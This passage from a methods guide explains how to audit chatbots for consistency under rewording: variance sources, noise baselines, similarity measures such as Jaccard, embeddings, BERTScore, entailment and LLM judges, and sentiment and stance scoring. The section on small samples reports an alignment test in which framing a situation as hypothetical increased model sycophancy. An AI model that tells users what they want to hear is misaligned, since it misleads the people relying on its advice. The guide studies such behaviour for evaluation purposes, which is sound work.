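Differences between questions are often the largest source of variation. On a programming benchmark, *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) found that these differences accounted for 59–95% of the variance in scores, depending on the model, and variation between repeated runs accounted for the rest.

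Messing found a similar pattern on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, using 200 questions, four prompt templates, three models and eight repeats. Differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the uncertainty in the average score. The templates, including their interactions with questions and models, accounted for only 2.7%, and accuracy ranged from 83.9% to 85.3% depending on the template.

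Messing had dropped a fifth template, which left out the instruction to answer with a letter. Without it, models wrote long answers, and many were cut off before they reached a choice. Counting those answers as wrong would have raised the templates' share of the uncertainty from 2.7% to 70%. A single faulty wording can therefore account for most of the measured wording effect, so an auditor should inspect any wording whose results stand apart from the others before reporting a large effect.

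The result also depends on what the auditor counts as a wording. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models ten prompts asking for unusual uses of a plastic bottle, and ran each prompt 100 times per model.

| Source of variance | Originality of the ideas | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
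| Model | 41% | 51% |
| Prompt | 36% | 4% |
| Repeat | 11% | 34% |
| Particular pairings of model and prompt | 12% | 11% |

Most of the 36% for originality came from several prompts that gave the model new instructions, rather than from rewording the same request. One told the model that it was the most creative person on the planet, and another told it to avoid generic ideas. The four minor variations, including a rephrasing and a version with typing errors, scored about the same as the basic prompt.

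The columns also show that the noise level in one set of answers can differ greatly depending on what is measured. Run-to-run variation accounted for about three times as large a share of the variance in the number of ideas as in their originality. An auditor therefore has to measure baseline noise for the same quantity that the audit reports.

*The Dice Roll Method* (Żatuchin, 2026) gives an example in which five repeats are ample for comparing different questions but too few for comparing rewordings of one question. The data are counts of the brands that chatbots recommend. Across 250 different questions, averages of five repeats had a reliability of 0.96, meaning that 96% of the variance among the averages reflected real differences between the questions. For five versions of one question about Valentine's gifts, the reliability was only 0.27, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.00 to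 0.52. The versions differed so little that most of the variance among their averages was run-to-run noise.

These figures warrant some caution. Żatuchin is affiliated with a company whose product uses the method, and withdrew several results from the paper's first version because they came from synthetic data. The two reliabilities were recalculated from real answers.

### Differences between days

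Identical questions can also get different answers because the system has changed. Vasilyev (2026), in *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, measured this through the providers' chat interfaces for five configurations: Mistral's chatbot in its "Think" mode, Gemini Flash 3.6, Claude Sonnet 5, and Claude Opus 5 at two effort settings. From 13 September to 12 October 2026, each configuration scored 40 actions of recent US presidents from −5 (very harmful) to +5 (very beneficial) and 15 hypothetical reforms from 1 to 5.

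Vasilyev ran each prompt twice a day, one run immediately after the other, each in a fresh chat. Both runs on a given day listed the items in the same order, and the order changed from day to day. Over the month this produced 16,500 scores.

The difference between the two runs on the same day gives the noise baseline. On the presidential actions, scores from the same configuration differed by an average of 0.27–0.39 points for Claude and Gemini and 0.55 for Mistral. Different chatbots on the same day differed by 0.67–0.88 points, which is above the baseline. The two settings of Claude Opus differed by 0.38 points, about as much as each setting differed between its own two runs, so the effort setting had no clear effect.

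The baseline is equally useful for interpreting outright contradictions. Two different configurations gave the same action opposite signs in 4.3% of comparisons. Some of this may reflect run-to-run variation rather than disagreement between chatbots, since Gemini's answers changed sign in nearly 4% of its same-day pairs. For the Claude configurations, the figure was below 1%.

In all five configurations, scores from consecutive days differed by 0.08–0.20 points more than scores from the same day. Vasilyev attributes this mainly to the new order of the items, since one more day of news could hardly change a judgement of something that happened months or years earlier. This resembles a wording effect, because the order of a list is an irrelevant part of the prompt and should not affect the score of any item. However, the order and the date always changed together. Running two different orders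 on the same day would have separated their effects.

After the first day, the differences grew slowly, by another 0.06–0.14 points over the next 24 days for every configuration except Mistral's. They grew much more for Mistral because of one of three service changes that Vasilyev found in the data:

- **Mistral.** On 27 September the company moved the account to a new version of its interface. Comments on the presidential actions went from an average of 31 characters to 90. The average size of the scores, ignoring the sign, fell from 3.20 to 2.50, and stated confidence fell by about a point. To a user, the main visible sign was a renamed menu option.
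- **Claude Sonnet 5.** On six days in September, the model gave August 2026 as the end of its training data, instead of January 2026. On those days its comments were 16% longer, and it rated the reforms lower and as less controversial.
- **Claude Opus 5.** On five days between 15 and 21 September, both effort settings gave much more neutral scores. The share of zeros rose to 8% at one setting and 14% at the other, from 0.3% and 2.5% on the other days before 22 September. The episode ended that day, when Anthropic released Opus 5.5. Vasilyev does not know the cause.

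An auditor could mistake any of these changes for a wording effect. One who put the original questions to Mistral's chatbot on 26 September and the reworded ones two days later would have seen milder, less confident answers and might have attributed the difference to the new wording. Auditors should therefore ask both versions close together in time, preferably in random order, even if that means asking the originals again after the main audit.

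The problem remains when a model is used through an API. Żatuchin notes that the provider may change how it processes and routes requests even when a customer requests a fixed version of the model.

Vasilyev concludes that chatbots' judgements of policies are robust. The scores support this across different chatbots and between tests a month apart, but they cannot show whether the judgements are robust to rewording, because each set of items had only one prompt.

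### Few repeats and few questions

A five-day project in July 2026 shows that rewording experiments with small samples are hard to interpret. It used three tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend), which measured honesty, attempts to persuade, and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). To leave room for repeated runs, the team used only two base prompts each for honesty and persuasion and three for sycophancy. GPT-4o mini produced 26 variations of the base prompts, from changes in formatting to changes in tone. Each of 14 models answered every base prompt 20 times and every variation 4 times.

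The results were noisy, and most variations raised scores for some models and lowered them for others. More capable models were not consistently steadier, and changing the tone did not consistently have larger effects than changing the formatting. On the sycophancy test, nearly all the models' scores changed more between variations than between repeats of the base prompt. This pattern was weaker on the other two tests. The clearest result was that presenting a situation as hypothetical increased sycophancy.

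With four repeats, such an experiment can miss large effects. The honesty test labelled each answer as honest or not, so a model's rate of honest answers to one variation could only be 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. If the true rate was 50%, the measured rate would have a standard deviation of 25 points from chance alone, and a wording effect of 10 or 20 points on a single prompt would be indistinguishable from noise. Averaging over 14 models reduces the noise, but it also cancels out effects that differ in direction between models. The lack of a pattern is therefore weak evidence that rewording is harmless.

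The positive results are tentative too. Three base prompts are too few to represent sycophancy in general, and some of the 26 variations changed more than the wording. For example, a user who describes a situation as hypothetical is arguably making a different request. About four of the 78 combinations of variation and test would also pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. Finally, averages of fewer answers vary more, so comparing variations with repeats is fair only if both average the same number of answers.

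A ranking can also look unstable because the samples behind it are small. In *AlienBench*, Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen (2026) asked ten models to describe an alien creature. Three LLM judges counted how many of ten features, such as how the creature moves, differed from those of animals on Earth. The basic prompt was "Imagine a creature that lives on an alien planet. Describe it in detail." Each model answered this prompt 30 times and each of five rewordings 10 times.

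Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen compared the model rankings from six wordings using rank correlation, which is 1 when two wordings put the models in the same order and about 0 when the orders are unrelated. They decided in advance to call a pair of wordings stable only if the correlation was at least 0.9 and the models' scores differed by no more than one point on average. Across the 15 pairs, the median correlation was 0.75, and only one pair reached 0.9. They conclude that researchers should not directly compare rankings from different wordings, but acknowledge that sampling noise may have contributed to the differences in ranking.

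The published scores allow a rough estimate of that noise. Under the basic prompt, the variance among the ten models' average scores was about 1.75. Individual descriptions by the same model had an average variance of about 3.1, so an average of ten descriptions has a noise variance of about 0.31. If every model answered the same prompt in two separate batches of ten, the correlation between the two sets of averages would be about

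1.65 / (1.65 + 0.31) = 0.84,

where 1.65 is the variance among the models after subtracting the noise in the averages of 30. The rank correlation would typically be slightly lower. Two batches with identical wording would therefore usually fail the 0.9 standard. The observed median of 0.75 leaves room for some effect of wording on the ranking, but much less than a comparison with 1, or even with 0.9, suggests. With 30 descriptions per wording, the expected correlation between identical prompts would rise to about 0.94.

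The same ten descriptions per wording were enough to reveal a large effect on the scores themselves. One rewording, which began "Picture an organism that lives on a planet other than Earth", raised every model's score and increased the average across the ten from 4.10 to 6.48. Chance would typically move that average by about 0.2 points. The word "organism" may have caused the increase, since it covers plants and microbes, whereas "creature" suggests an animal.

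## Measuring whether two answers mean the same

A program can easily check whether two multiple-choice answers match, but most chatbot answers are prose, and two replies to the same question seldom use the same words. Auditors can compare them using five kinds of measure: word overlap, cosine similarity of embeddings, token matching, entailment, and judgment by another language model.

The table shows how these measures differ on four pairs of chatbot answers to "Should the city ban cars from the centre?" Each row pairs the reply "The city should ban cars from the centre" with another possible reply.

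| Pair | The other reply | How it relates to the original reply |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "Yes, keep private vehicles out of downtown." | Same stance, different words |
| Reversal | "The city should not ban cars from the centre." | Opposite stance, nearly the same words |
| Caveat | "The city should ban cars from the centre, though shops may suffer." | Same stance, with something added |
| Refusal | "I can't say whether the city should ban cars from the centre." | No stance |

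### Word overlap

The simplest measure is Jaccard similarity, which takes in two sets of words and puts out a number from 0 to 1. It divides the number of different words that the texts share by the number of different words that appear in either:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

The original reply has seven different words, because "the" occurs twice. The reversal contains all seven plus "not", so it scores 7/8, or 0.88. The paraphrase has seven different words and shares none with the original, so it scores 0/14, or 0. The caveat and the refusal each add four words to the original seven, so both score 7/11, or 0.64.

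The opposite answer therefore gets the highest score and the equivalent answer the lowest. These sentences are extreme, but the pattern is common. People can reverse a statement by changing one word, but restating it means replacing most of the words. In *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, Frias (2026) audited software that uses similarity scores to check whether a rewritten instruction still means the same. Reversed instructions had an average Jaccard similarity of about 0.72 with the originals, compared with about 0.06 for faithful restatements.

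Jaccard similarity is still useful for checking whether a reworded question is a near-copy of the original. It also needs no model, so anyone can recompute it exactly.

### Embeddings and cosine similarity

An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, usually about a thousand but sometimes several thousand, and gives similar lists to texts on similar matters. Cosine similarity compares two such lists, a and b:

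cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|).

Here a · b means multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding up the results, and |a| is the square root of the sum of the squares of the numbers in a. The score is 1 if the lists point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

Imagine an embedding with only two numbers, one for how much the text is about cars in city centres and one for its stance on a ban. A reply in favour might be (3, 1) and a reply against (3, −1). Their cosine similarity is

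(3 × 3 + 1 × (−1)) / (√10 × √10) = 8/10 = 0.8.

The replies disagree completely, but the shared topic contributes 9 to the numerator and the disagreement only −1. If topic and stance had equal weight, the replies' vectors would be (1, 1) and (1, −1), and their similarity would be 0.

Real embeddings don't store topic or stance in a single position, but the same arithmetic applies. *The Proxy Presumption* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) divides an embedding into the part a researcher wants to measure and everything else, such as topic, style and length. If the second part is much larger, it largely determines the cosine similarity.

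Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) found in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* that cosine similarity can even be arbitrary. They studied simple recommender systems, which learn one embedding for each user and one for each item. The system predicts a user's interest in an item, such as a film, from the product a · b of their embeddings, without dividing by the lengths. If two films have the embeddings (1, 1) and (1, −1), their cosine similarity is 0. If we then multiply the first number of every film's embedding by 3 and divide the first number of every user's by 3, all the products and predictions stay the same. But the two films' embeddings are now (3, 1) and (3, −1), and their cosine similarity is 0.8. One common training method does not determine which of these versions the system learns.

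Steck and colleagues proved this only for linear models, though they expect similar or worse problems in deep neural networks. One remedy they propose is to train a model directly on cosine similarity. Reimers and Gurevych (2019), in *Sentence-BERT*, did this in one version of their widely used embedding method, training the model to bring its cosine similarities close to human ratings. Scores from such a model are not arbitrary in this sense, but they still depend on what the raters counted as similar.

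### Embeddings and negation

Embedding models often give a sentence and its negation a high similarity score. One popular model gives "climate change is real" and "climate change is not real" a cosine similarity of 0.9, according to *Measuring Belief Dynamics on Twitter* (2022).

*Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) compared negations with true paraphrases. Human raters had judged "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" and "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity" to be almost equivalent. Nine embedding models gave this pair similarity scores of 0.82 to 0.95, and gave the first sentence and its negation 0.93 to 0.97. Eight models scored the negation higher than the paraphrase, and the ninth scored them equally.

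That example is worse than average. On a larger set of close paraphrases, eight models scored the paraphrase above the negation 77% of the time on average. Cao raised this to 82% by giving more weight to the embedding positions that respond most to negation. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) reports that further training on examples of negation and hedging also helps.

Frias's audit helps explain why the results vary so much. In ordinary test sentences, the reversals share most of their words with the original and the paraphrases share few, so a model that responds mainly to wording ranks them in the wrong order. Frias therefore also wrote reversals and paraphrases with the same degree of word overlap with the original. On these, the two best embedding models scored a randomly chosen paraphrase above a randomly chosen reversal 79–90% of the time, compared with 50% by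 chance. Embeddings can evidently register a reversal, but in ordinary text shared words tend to hide it. The test was small, with ten pairs of each kind per task and labels from one person.

The software that Frias audited used a weaker embedding model and flagged a change only when similarity fell below 0.60. It missed all 56 changes of meaning, all of which scored at least 0.83. One of them replaced "withhold the study drug" with "administer the study drug" and scored 0.96. Changes from "must" to "should" and changes in quantity were the hardest to detect from the scores, harder than negation, and either could matter greatly in an audit of medical or legal advice.

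Long answers make a small but important change harder to detect. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives two long sentences about grant funding that differ only in the words "very well". Their similarity was 0.96, and negating one raised it to 0.98. *Finding Meaning in Embeddings* (2026) found that embedding models differ sharply in how far negating a sentence moves its embedding. According to *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (2026), a model ignores any text beyond the length it can process. If a long answer gives its recommendation in the last paragraph, the score may not reflect it.

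### Token matching with BERTScore

An embedding of a whole answer compresses everything into one list. BERTScore, which Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019) introduced, instead gives every token its own embedding, which depends on the words around it. For each token in one answer, it finds the most similar token in the other. If the answers have m and n tokens, with embeddings a_i and b_j, the calculation is

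P = (1/m) Σ_i max_j cos(a_i, b_j)

R = (1/n) Σ_j max_i cos(a_i, b_j)

BERTScore = 2PR / (P + R).

P is high if everything in the first answer has a counterpart in the second, and R is high if everything in the second has a counterpart in the first. The final formula combines P and R into one number.

BERTScore handles the paraphrase much better than Jaccard similarity, because "cars" can match "vehicles" and "centre" can match "downtown". Zhang and colleagues found that it agreed with human judgements of translations and image captions better than earlier measures did. Researchers have since used it to measure consistency. *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (2025), for example, describes asking each of 63 questions ten times and averaging the BERTScore over the 45 pairs of answers to each question.

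A reversal still gets a high score. If each word counts as one token, the original reply has eight tokens and the reversal has nine. Suppose the eight shared words match perfectly and "not" matches nothing. Then one average is 1, the other is 8/9, and the BERTScore is 0.94. In practice "not" also changes the embeddings of the words near it, but one word has little influence on an average over hundreds of tokens.

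### Entailment in both directions

One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. An entailment model takes two texts and labels the first as entailing the second, contradicting it or doing neither. Running the model in both directions tests whether two answers are equivalent, since answers that entail each other are true under the same conditions.

In principle, this test separates all four pairs. The paraphrase and the original entail each other, at least if "private vehicles" means cars. The reversal contradicts the original. The longer reply, with the caveat, entails the original, but the original does not entail it. Neither the refusal nor the original entails the other. An auditor who ran the test in only one direction could mistake the reply with the caveat for a full match.

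Entailment models are less reliable than the principle behind them. *Negation is Not Semantic* (2026) reviews evidence that early training collections rewarded shortcuts, such as looking for matching words or for "no". As a result, models may label contradictions as agreement when the two texts share many words, as they do in the reversal. When Frias replaced the similarity score with an entailment model, the model scored 0.83 on one set of instructions but 0.53 on a set written separately, on a scale where 0.5 is chance.

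Long answers are also harder to compare. Two 300-word answers almost never entail each other completely, because each is likely to include some detail that the other leaves out. A strict test would class nearly every pair as different, even if they made the same recommendation. The test works better if it compares only the sentence that states each answer's conclusion, but then the result depends on who or what picks that sentence.

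### A language model as judge

An LLM judge is given both answers and an instruction, and returns a label or a score. In *ELOQUENT 2024*, Sahlgren, Karlgren and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 Turbo "Do the following texts mean the same thing?" and requested a score from 0 to 5. The texts were answers from five models to 15 sets of questions that varied in vocabulary, formality or spelling.

In one set, the user asked for help with the rules of football. When the user mentioned "college friends", four of the five models explained American football, and when the user mentioned "university friends", they explained soccer. The judge gave these models scores of 0 to 2, and gave 5 to GPT-4 Turbo, whose answers did not switch sports. A low score can also result from a problem with the questions. In a set about a distressing encounter with a colleague, one version mentioned post-traumatic stress disorder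 and another attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. All five models scored 1, although a user would want different advice for different conditions.

The advantage of a judge is that the auditor can tell it which differences matter. For some sets, Sahlgren and colleagues told the judge to ignore one difference, such as whether the answer addressed a mother or a father. If the auditor asks "Do these mean the same?" about the city-centre replies, the judge has to decide whether a caveat counts as a difference. The auditor could instead ask "Do these take the same position, opposite positions, or does either take none?", which has a clear answer for all four pairs.

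The judge's own biases may affect the scores. GPT-4 Turbo was also one of the five models tested, and its answers scored 56 points in total, against 41 to 45 for the others. Its answers may have been more consistent, as the football example suggests, but a model may also be more likely to rate answers in its own style as consistent. Sahlgren and colleagues do not claim that the scores are reliable, but found them fairly stable when they varied the instruction slightly and tried other OpenAI models.

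The next table compares the five measures. The Jaccard scores are exact. The other entries are expected results, based on how each measure works and assuming, for entailment and the judge, that the model makes no mistakes.

| Measure | Paraphrase | Reversal | Caveat | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaccard similarity | 0 | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Cosine similarity | Fairly high | Very high | Very high | High |
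| BERTScore | Moderate | Very high | High | High |
| Entailment in both directions | Both ways | Contradiction | One way only | Neither way |
| LLM judge asked about position | Same | Opposite | Same | No position |

The refusal repeats the question, so it scores high on two of the first three measures and a middling 0.64 on the other, Jaccard. A refusal that only said "I can't help with that" would score low. Auditors should therefore identify refusals before computing any similarity.

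A broader test compares the measures with people's ratings. In *Estimating LLM Consistency* (Wu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), 2,976 people rated how similar pairs of answers were in meaning. Three small models had split 100 prompts between them and answered each one ten times. An embedding measure had the highest rank correlation with the ratings, at 0.75, but two measures of word overlap reached 0.73 and 0.74, and BERTScore reached 0.71. For two of the models, correlations were 0.82 to 0.91 on questions about short stories but only 0.58 to 0.70 on prompts from real users, which are closer to the questions used in an audit. These correlations do not show that the measures would detect a reversal, since reversals may be rare among repeated answers to one prompt.

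### The 0.8 threshold

A common convention treats two texts as paraphrases if their cosine similarity is above 0.8. Alavi, Nozari and Luangrath (2025) state this convention in *Cost Transparency of Enterprise AI Adoption*. They also call scores of 0.7 to 0.8 strong similarity, and trace both thresholds to the performance of Sentence-BERT on a standard collection of sentence pairs.

That performance cannot justify a threshold, because Reimers and Gurevych measured the rank correlation between cosine similarities and human ratings, which depends only on the order of the scores. If another model replaced every similarity s with 0.6 + 0.4s, the rank correlation would stay the same, but a pair that scored 0.5 would score 0.8. The E5 models behave rather like this. In Cao's study, they gave scores of 0.6 to 1 even to pairs that people had rated as very dissimilar.

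Raters scored the pairs from 0 to 5. A score of 4, or 0.8 of the maximum, meant that the texts were mostly equivalent and differed only in unimportant details. Cao found that cosine similarity rises with the human scores, but its absolute values do not match their scale.

The best threshold also differs greatly between embedding models. *Automated Motif Indexing on the Arabian Nights* (2026) used cosine similarity to find sentences that express a given story motif. Its thresholds were 0.25 for Nvidia's model, 0.32 for Jina's, 0.46 for Google's, 0.73 for Mistral's and 0.77 for T5. These thresholds would be different for another task.

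Opinions are especially difficult to compare. According to *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data* (2026), related texts typically have similarity scores that fall within a band only 0.05 to 0.10 wide, even when they express opposite sentiments. Reimers and Gurevych tested Sentence-BERT on arguments about gun control, gay marriage and the death penalty. Its rank correlation with human ratings was about 0.75 when the training data covered all three topics, but 0.51 to 0.53 on a topic it had not been trained on.

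Frias tested a software tool for grading answers that, by default, accepts any answer with an embedding similarity above 0.8. It accepted between 43% and 85% of the wrong answers, depending on the embedding model. Two answers that score above 0.8 may paraphrase each other, say opposite things or merely share a topic.

### Two baselines for a similarity score

To interpret the similarity between answers to an original question and a reworded one, an auditor needs two other figures from the same embedding model. One is the noise baseline, here the similarity between repeats. The other is the similarity between answers to different questions on the same topic, which shows how much of the score comes from the topic alone. The reworded answers can then be placed on the scale between them:

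position = (rewordings − different questions) / (repeats − different questions).

A position near 100% means rewording made little difference to the text beyond run-to-run variation. A position near 0% means the answers have no more in common than answers to different questions. The same score of 0.78 can lead to very different conclusions, as these invented figures show.

| Rewordings | Repeats | Different questions | Position |
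|---|---|---|---|
| 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 95% |
| 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 80% |
| 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 32% |

Alavi and colleagues obtained exactly this score, an average similarity of 0.78, when they had GPT-4 Turbo answer 15,961 pairs of prompts that differed in politeness. Following the convention, they describe the paired answers as strongly similar and close to paraphrases. But the comparison has no repeat baseline, so the score does not show whether politeness changed the content. Their human raters found no difference in quality between the two sets. This is better evidence that politeness did no harm, though two equally good answers can give different advice.

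Replies from the same model to the same message often have a similarity below 0.8, the usual threshold for counting them as paraphrases. In *Semantic Variability of LLM-Generated Replies Across LLMs*, Hao (2026) had four OpenAI models reply 100 times to each of 61 chat messages. When the models were not shown the earlier conversation, the average similarity was 0.75 to 0.78 between replies from the same model to the same message, and 0.44 to 0.60 between replies from different models.

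Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026), in *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, used a repeat baseline to compare ChatGPT's chat interface with the API. They put 401 multiple-choice questions about social bias and safety to the same model, GPT-5.3 Instant, in both ways. Each question ran three times with web search and three times without, for a total of 4,812 responses. The average cosine similarity of the explanations was:

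| Answers compared | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| Two API answers to the same question | 0.80 |
| Two chat answers to the same question | 0.86 |
| An API answer and a chat answer to the same question | 0.63 |

The similarity between the interfaces (0.63) was well below both repeat baselines, so run-to-run variation cannot explain the gap. It is unclear how much of the gap reflects a difference in meaning, because length and style also affect embeddings, and chat answers were generally longer. A baseline from different questions on the same topics would have shown how far 0.63 is from the similarity of unrelated content.

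In the same study, which system looked more consistent depended on the measure. Without web search, API answers shared more words with each other than chat answers did, with Jaccard similarities of 0.59 against 0.40 on the bias questions and 0.77 against 0.48 on the safety questions. Chat answers, however, had higher cosine similarity. Encarnación and colleagues conclude that chat answers vary more in wording but less in meaning. The results may also differ because the two measures covered different texts. The cosine analysis left out answers with almost no explanation, and 39% of the API's answers to the safety questions without search consisted only of the chosen option. Such answers can match word for word, which would raise the API's Jaccard score but not its cosine similarity.

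Even with both baselines, an average can hide reversed conclusions. If 5 answers out of 100 reversed their conclusion but kept nearly all their words, the average similarity could rise. An auditor can test for this by reversing the conclusions of some of the chatbot's answers by hand and scoring them against the originals. If the reversed answers score as high as repeats, the measure cannot detect a change of stance in that audit, whatever the average.

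### Similar questions, similar answers and stable findings

Two questions can be very similar and still get different answers. Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested this on the instructions given to LLM judges. They took established instructions for grading qualities such as answer correctness or dialogue quality, and had Claude 3 Opus write four new versions of each. The versions had an average cosine similarity of 0.93, well above the 0.8 threshold, but a Jaccard similarity of only 0.38. Human annotators rated the extent to which the versions asked for the same task at an average of 76 out of 100.

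Five models then graded the same material under each version, at a temperature close to 0. To measure how far the verdicts agreed, Subasic and colleagues used Fleiss' kappa, a form of

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It was 0.89 when the judges received the identical instruction five times, but fell to 0.24 across the reworded instructions. Breaking the results down by task and model gives a higher average of 0.40, which is still less than half the 0.89 baseline. Ten human annotators who worked from the same reworded instructions reached 0.80.

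Some of this drop may come from changes in meaning as well as wording. One original instruction asks whether a response is "understandable", and its new version asks whether it is "clear and easy to comprehend". A response can be understandable without being easy to comprehend, so a judge could reasonably answer yes to one and no to the other. The low temperature also matters, because at a temperature of 0.7, kappa for the identical instruction was only 0.39. A judge running at that setting would often give inconsistent answers even without any rewording.

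More similar instructions did not produce more consistent verdicts. The correlation between the two was −0.11, indistinguishable from zero, but nearly all the similarity scores were between 0.92 and 0.95, and such a narrow range could hide a real relationship. Scores in this range came with kappas anywhere from 0 to 0.7, so a high similarity score does not ensure consistent verdicts.

When rewording a judge's instructions changes its verdicts, its ranking of models does not always change. Subasic and colleagues also had a judge rank four models under each version of the instructions. On one set of dialogues, which the judge scored from 1 to 10, the ranking never changed, although Fleiss' kappa for this type of grading averaged only 0.28. Kappa treats a 7 and an 8 as a complete disagreement, but the difference may barely affect a ranking based on averages. On a set of factual questions, models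 changed places in 43% of comparisons, although kappa for grading correctness was higher, at 0.47. Rankings can change this often when the models' scores are close.

In the comparison of ChatGPT's interfaces, explanations differed much more between the API and the chat interface than between repeated answers from the same interface, but the chosen options differed only slightly more often. On the bias questions without search, the options differed in 8.9% of pairs of API answers, 10.0% of pairs of chat answers, and 13.0% of pairs with one answer from each. An audit would therefore find a small difference between the interfaces if it compared options and a large one if it compared explanations.

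A similarity of 0.93 between the original and reworded questions is evidence only about the questions. To find out whether the answers stayed the same, an auditor has to compare them with answers from repeats of the original question, using a measure that can detect a reversal. The auditor also has to recalculate the finding from the answers to the reworded questions to see whether it is stable.

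## Measuring whether two answers agree in sentiment and stance

After a rewording, a chatbot may give the same advice in gloomier language, and an auditor who compares only meaning can miss the change. If the auditor compares only how positive the answers sound, they can miss a reversal of the advice when the chatbot stays just as cheerful.

### Sentiment, tone and stance

Sentiment is how positive or negative a text's language is. Tone is how a text addresses its reader, for example warmly, bluntly or formally, and sentiment captures only part of it. Stance is the position a text takes on a particular question or proposal. *A Social Media Analysis of Discourse on the Israel--Palestine Conflict on Telegram* (2026) explains that researchers have to specify that question or proposal in advance and usually label each text as in favour, against or neither.

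The three can come apart, as in these replies to "Should the city ban cars from the centre?"

| Reply | Sentiment | Tone | Stance on the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| "What a thoughtful idea, and I love your enthusiasm! I'd still keep the centre open to cars." | Positive | Warm | Against |
| "Traffic fumes sicken and kill residents. Ban cars." | Negative | Blunt | In favour |
| "The council will vote on the proposal in May." | Neutral | Formal | Neither |

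An auditor should label an answer's position on the claim, because the meaning of "yes" depends on how the question is worded. *ChatGPT Reads Your Tone and Responds Accordingly* (2025) describes a test with 52 questions, each in a neutral, a positive and a negative version. One neutral version asks whether justice is harsher for people from minorities, so "yes" supports that claim. The negative version calls the claim dubious and invites the model to agree, so "yes" rejects it.

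People often express support in negative language. Aldayel and Magdy (2019), in *Assessing Sentiment of the Expressed Stance on Social Media*, compared sentiment and stance labels for about 10,000 tweets on nine controversial topics. Of the supportive tweets, 56% in one collection and 54% in the other were negative in sentiment. For example, one negative tweet supported concern about the climate by calling climate change the world's biggest terror threat. Another tweet opposed immigration in positive language, thanking Donald Trump for protecting the border.

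### How a word list produces a score

VADER (Hutto and Gilbert, 2014) is a free program that scores sentiment from a list of words. Ten people rated each of more than 9,000 words, abbreviations and emoticons from −4 (extremely negative) to +4 (extremely positive). Hutto and Gilbert kept the roughly 7,500 that had a non-zero average and whose ratings did not vary too much. "Good" has a value of 1.9, "great" 3.1 and "horrible" −2.5.

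Five rules then adjust these values. Exclamation marks and capital letters strengthen them, and words such as "extremely" or "marginally" raise or lower them. A negation among the three words before a listed word reverses its value, and "but" shifts the weight to whatever follows it. Hutto and Gilbert illustrate the last rule with "The food here is great, but the service is horrible". The calculation goes like this:

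1. "Great" contributes 3.1 and "horrible" −2.5. The other words contribute nothing.
2. "But" halves the values before it and multiplies those after it by 1.5, which gives 1.55 and −3.75.
3. The sum, S, is −2.20.
4. The program converts the sum to a score between −1 and +1, using the formula in Hutto, Klein and colleagues' *Source code for nltk.sentiment.vader*:

score = S / √(S² + 15) = −2.20 / √(4.84 + 15) = −0.49.

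Researchers typically call a score of 0.05 or more positive and −0.05 or less negative, according to the program's PyPI documentation, *VADER-Sentiment-Analysis*. But *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) uses cut-offs of 0.5 and −0.5, which would make the restaurant sentence neutral.

Hutto and Gilbert designed VADER for short texts, and it performs well on them. On tweets, its scores correlated at 0.88 with the average rating of 20 people, about as closely as a single rater's did. Hutto and Gilbert also tested it on reviews and newspaper editorials, but only after splitting these into sentence-length pieces.

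### Long and hedged answers

Chatbot answers often run to hundreds of words, and VADER's formula does not correct for length. A sentence whose word values add up to 0.3 scores 0.08, which is barely positive. An answer of 28 such sentences has a sum of 8.4 and scores 0.91, even though each sentence is only barely positive.

The score of a long answer can also change sign easily. Suppose the positive words in an answer add up to 30 and the negative words to −27. The sum is then 3 and the score is 0.61. Two more words as negative as "horrible" would bring the sum to −2 and the score to −0.46. In an answer of several hundred words, a reader might hardly notice the difference.

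The rules cause further problems in texts longer than one sentence. In the version that Hutto, Klein and colleagues adapted for NLTK, a Python library for language processing, the program finds the first "but" in the text and applies the rule to everything before and after it. A "but" in the first sentence of a long answer therefore strengthens every listed word in the later sentences. This version also looks up a repeated word at its first position. In "This is not good for children, but it is good for adults", it treats both uses of "good" as negated and scores the sentence −0.59. The score would be 0.48 if the program read the second "good" correctly.

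VADER also has no rule for the hedges "may", "might" or "could", so "the service might be horrible" scores the same as "the service is horrible". It misses a negation that comes more than three words before the sentiment word, so "I do not think this is a good idea" scores 0.44, the same as "The book was good".

Sentiment scores based on a word list reflect a text's subject as well as its attitude. *AIPsy-Affect* (2026) tested VADER, which uses such a list, on short clinical scenes written without emotion words. VADER still reacted to words such as "death" in scenes about medical failure and "withdrawal" in scenes about financial betrayal. A calm, accurate answer about cancer may score as negative for the same reason.

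VADER's documentation recommends splitting longer texts into sentences and scoring each one. Averaging those scores removes the effect of length and limits the effect of each "but" to its own sentence, but hedges and subject matter still affect the result.

### Trained classifiers and language models

A trained classifier learns from texts that people have labelled, so it can use context that a word list ignores. Its accuracy depends on how closely new texts resemble those it learned from. The emotion classifier in *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (2026) learned from tweets, Reddit posts, students' self-reports and television dialogue, all of which are unlike a chatbot's advice. The classifier also processes only the first 512 tokens of a document, roughly 400 English words, so it would miss a recommendation at the end of a longer answer.

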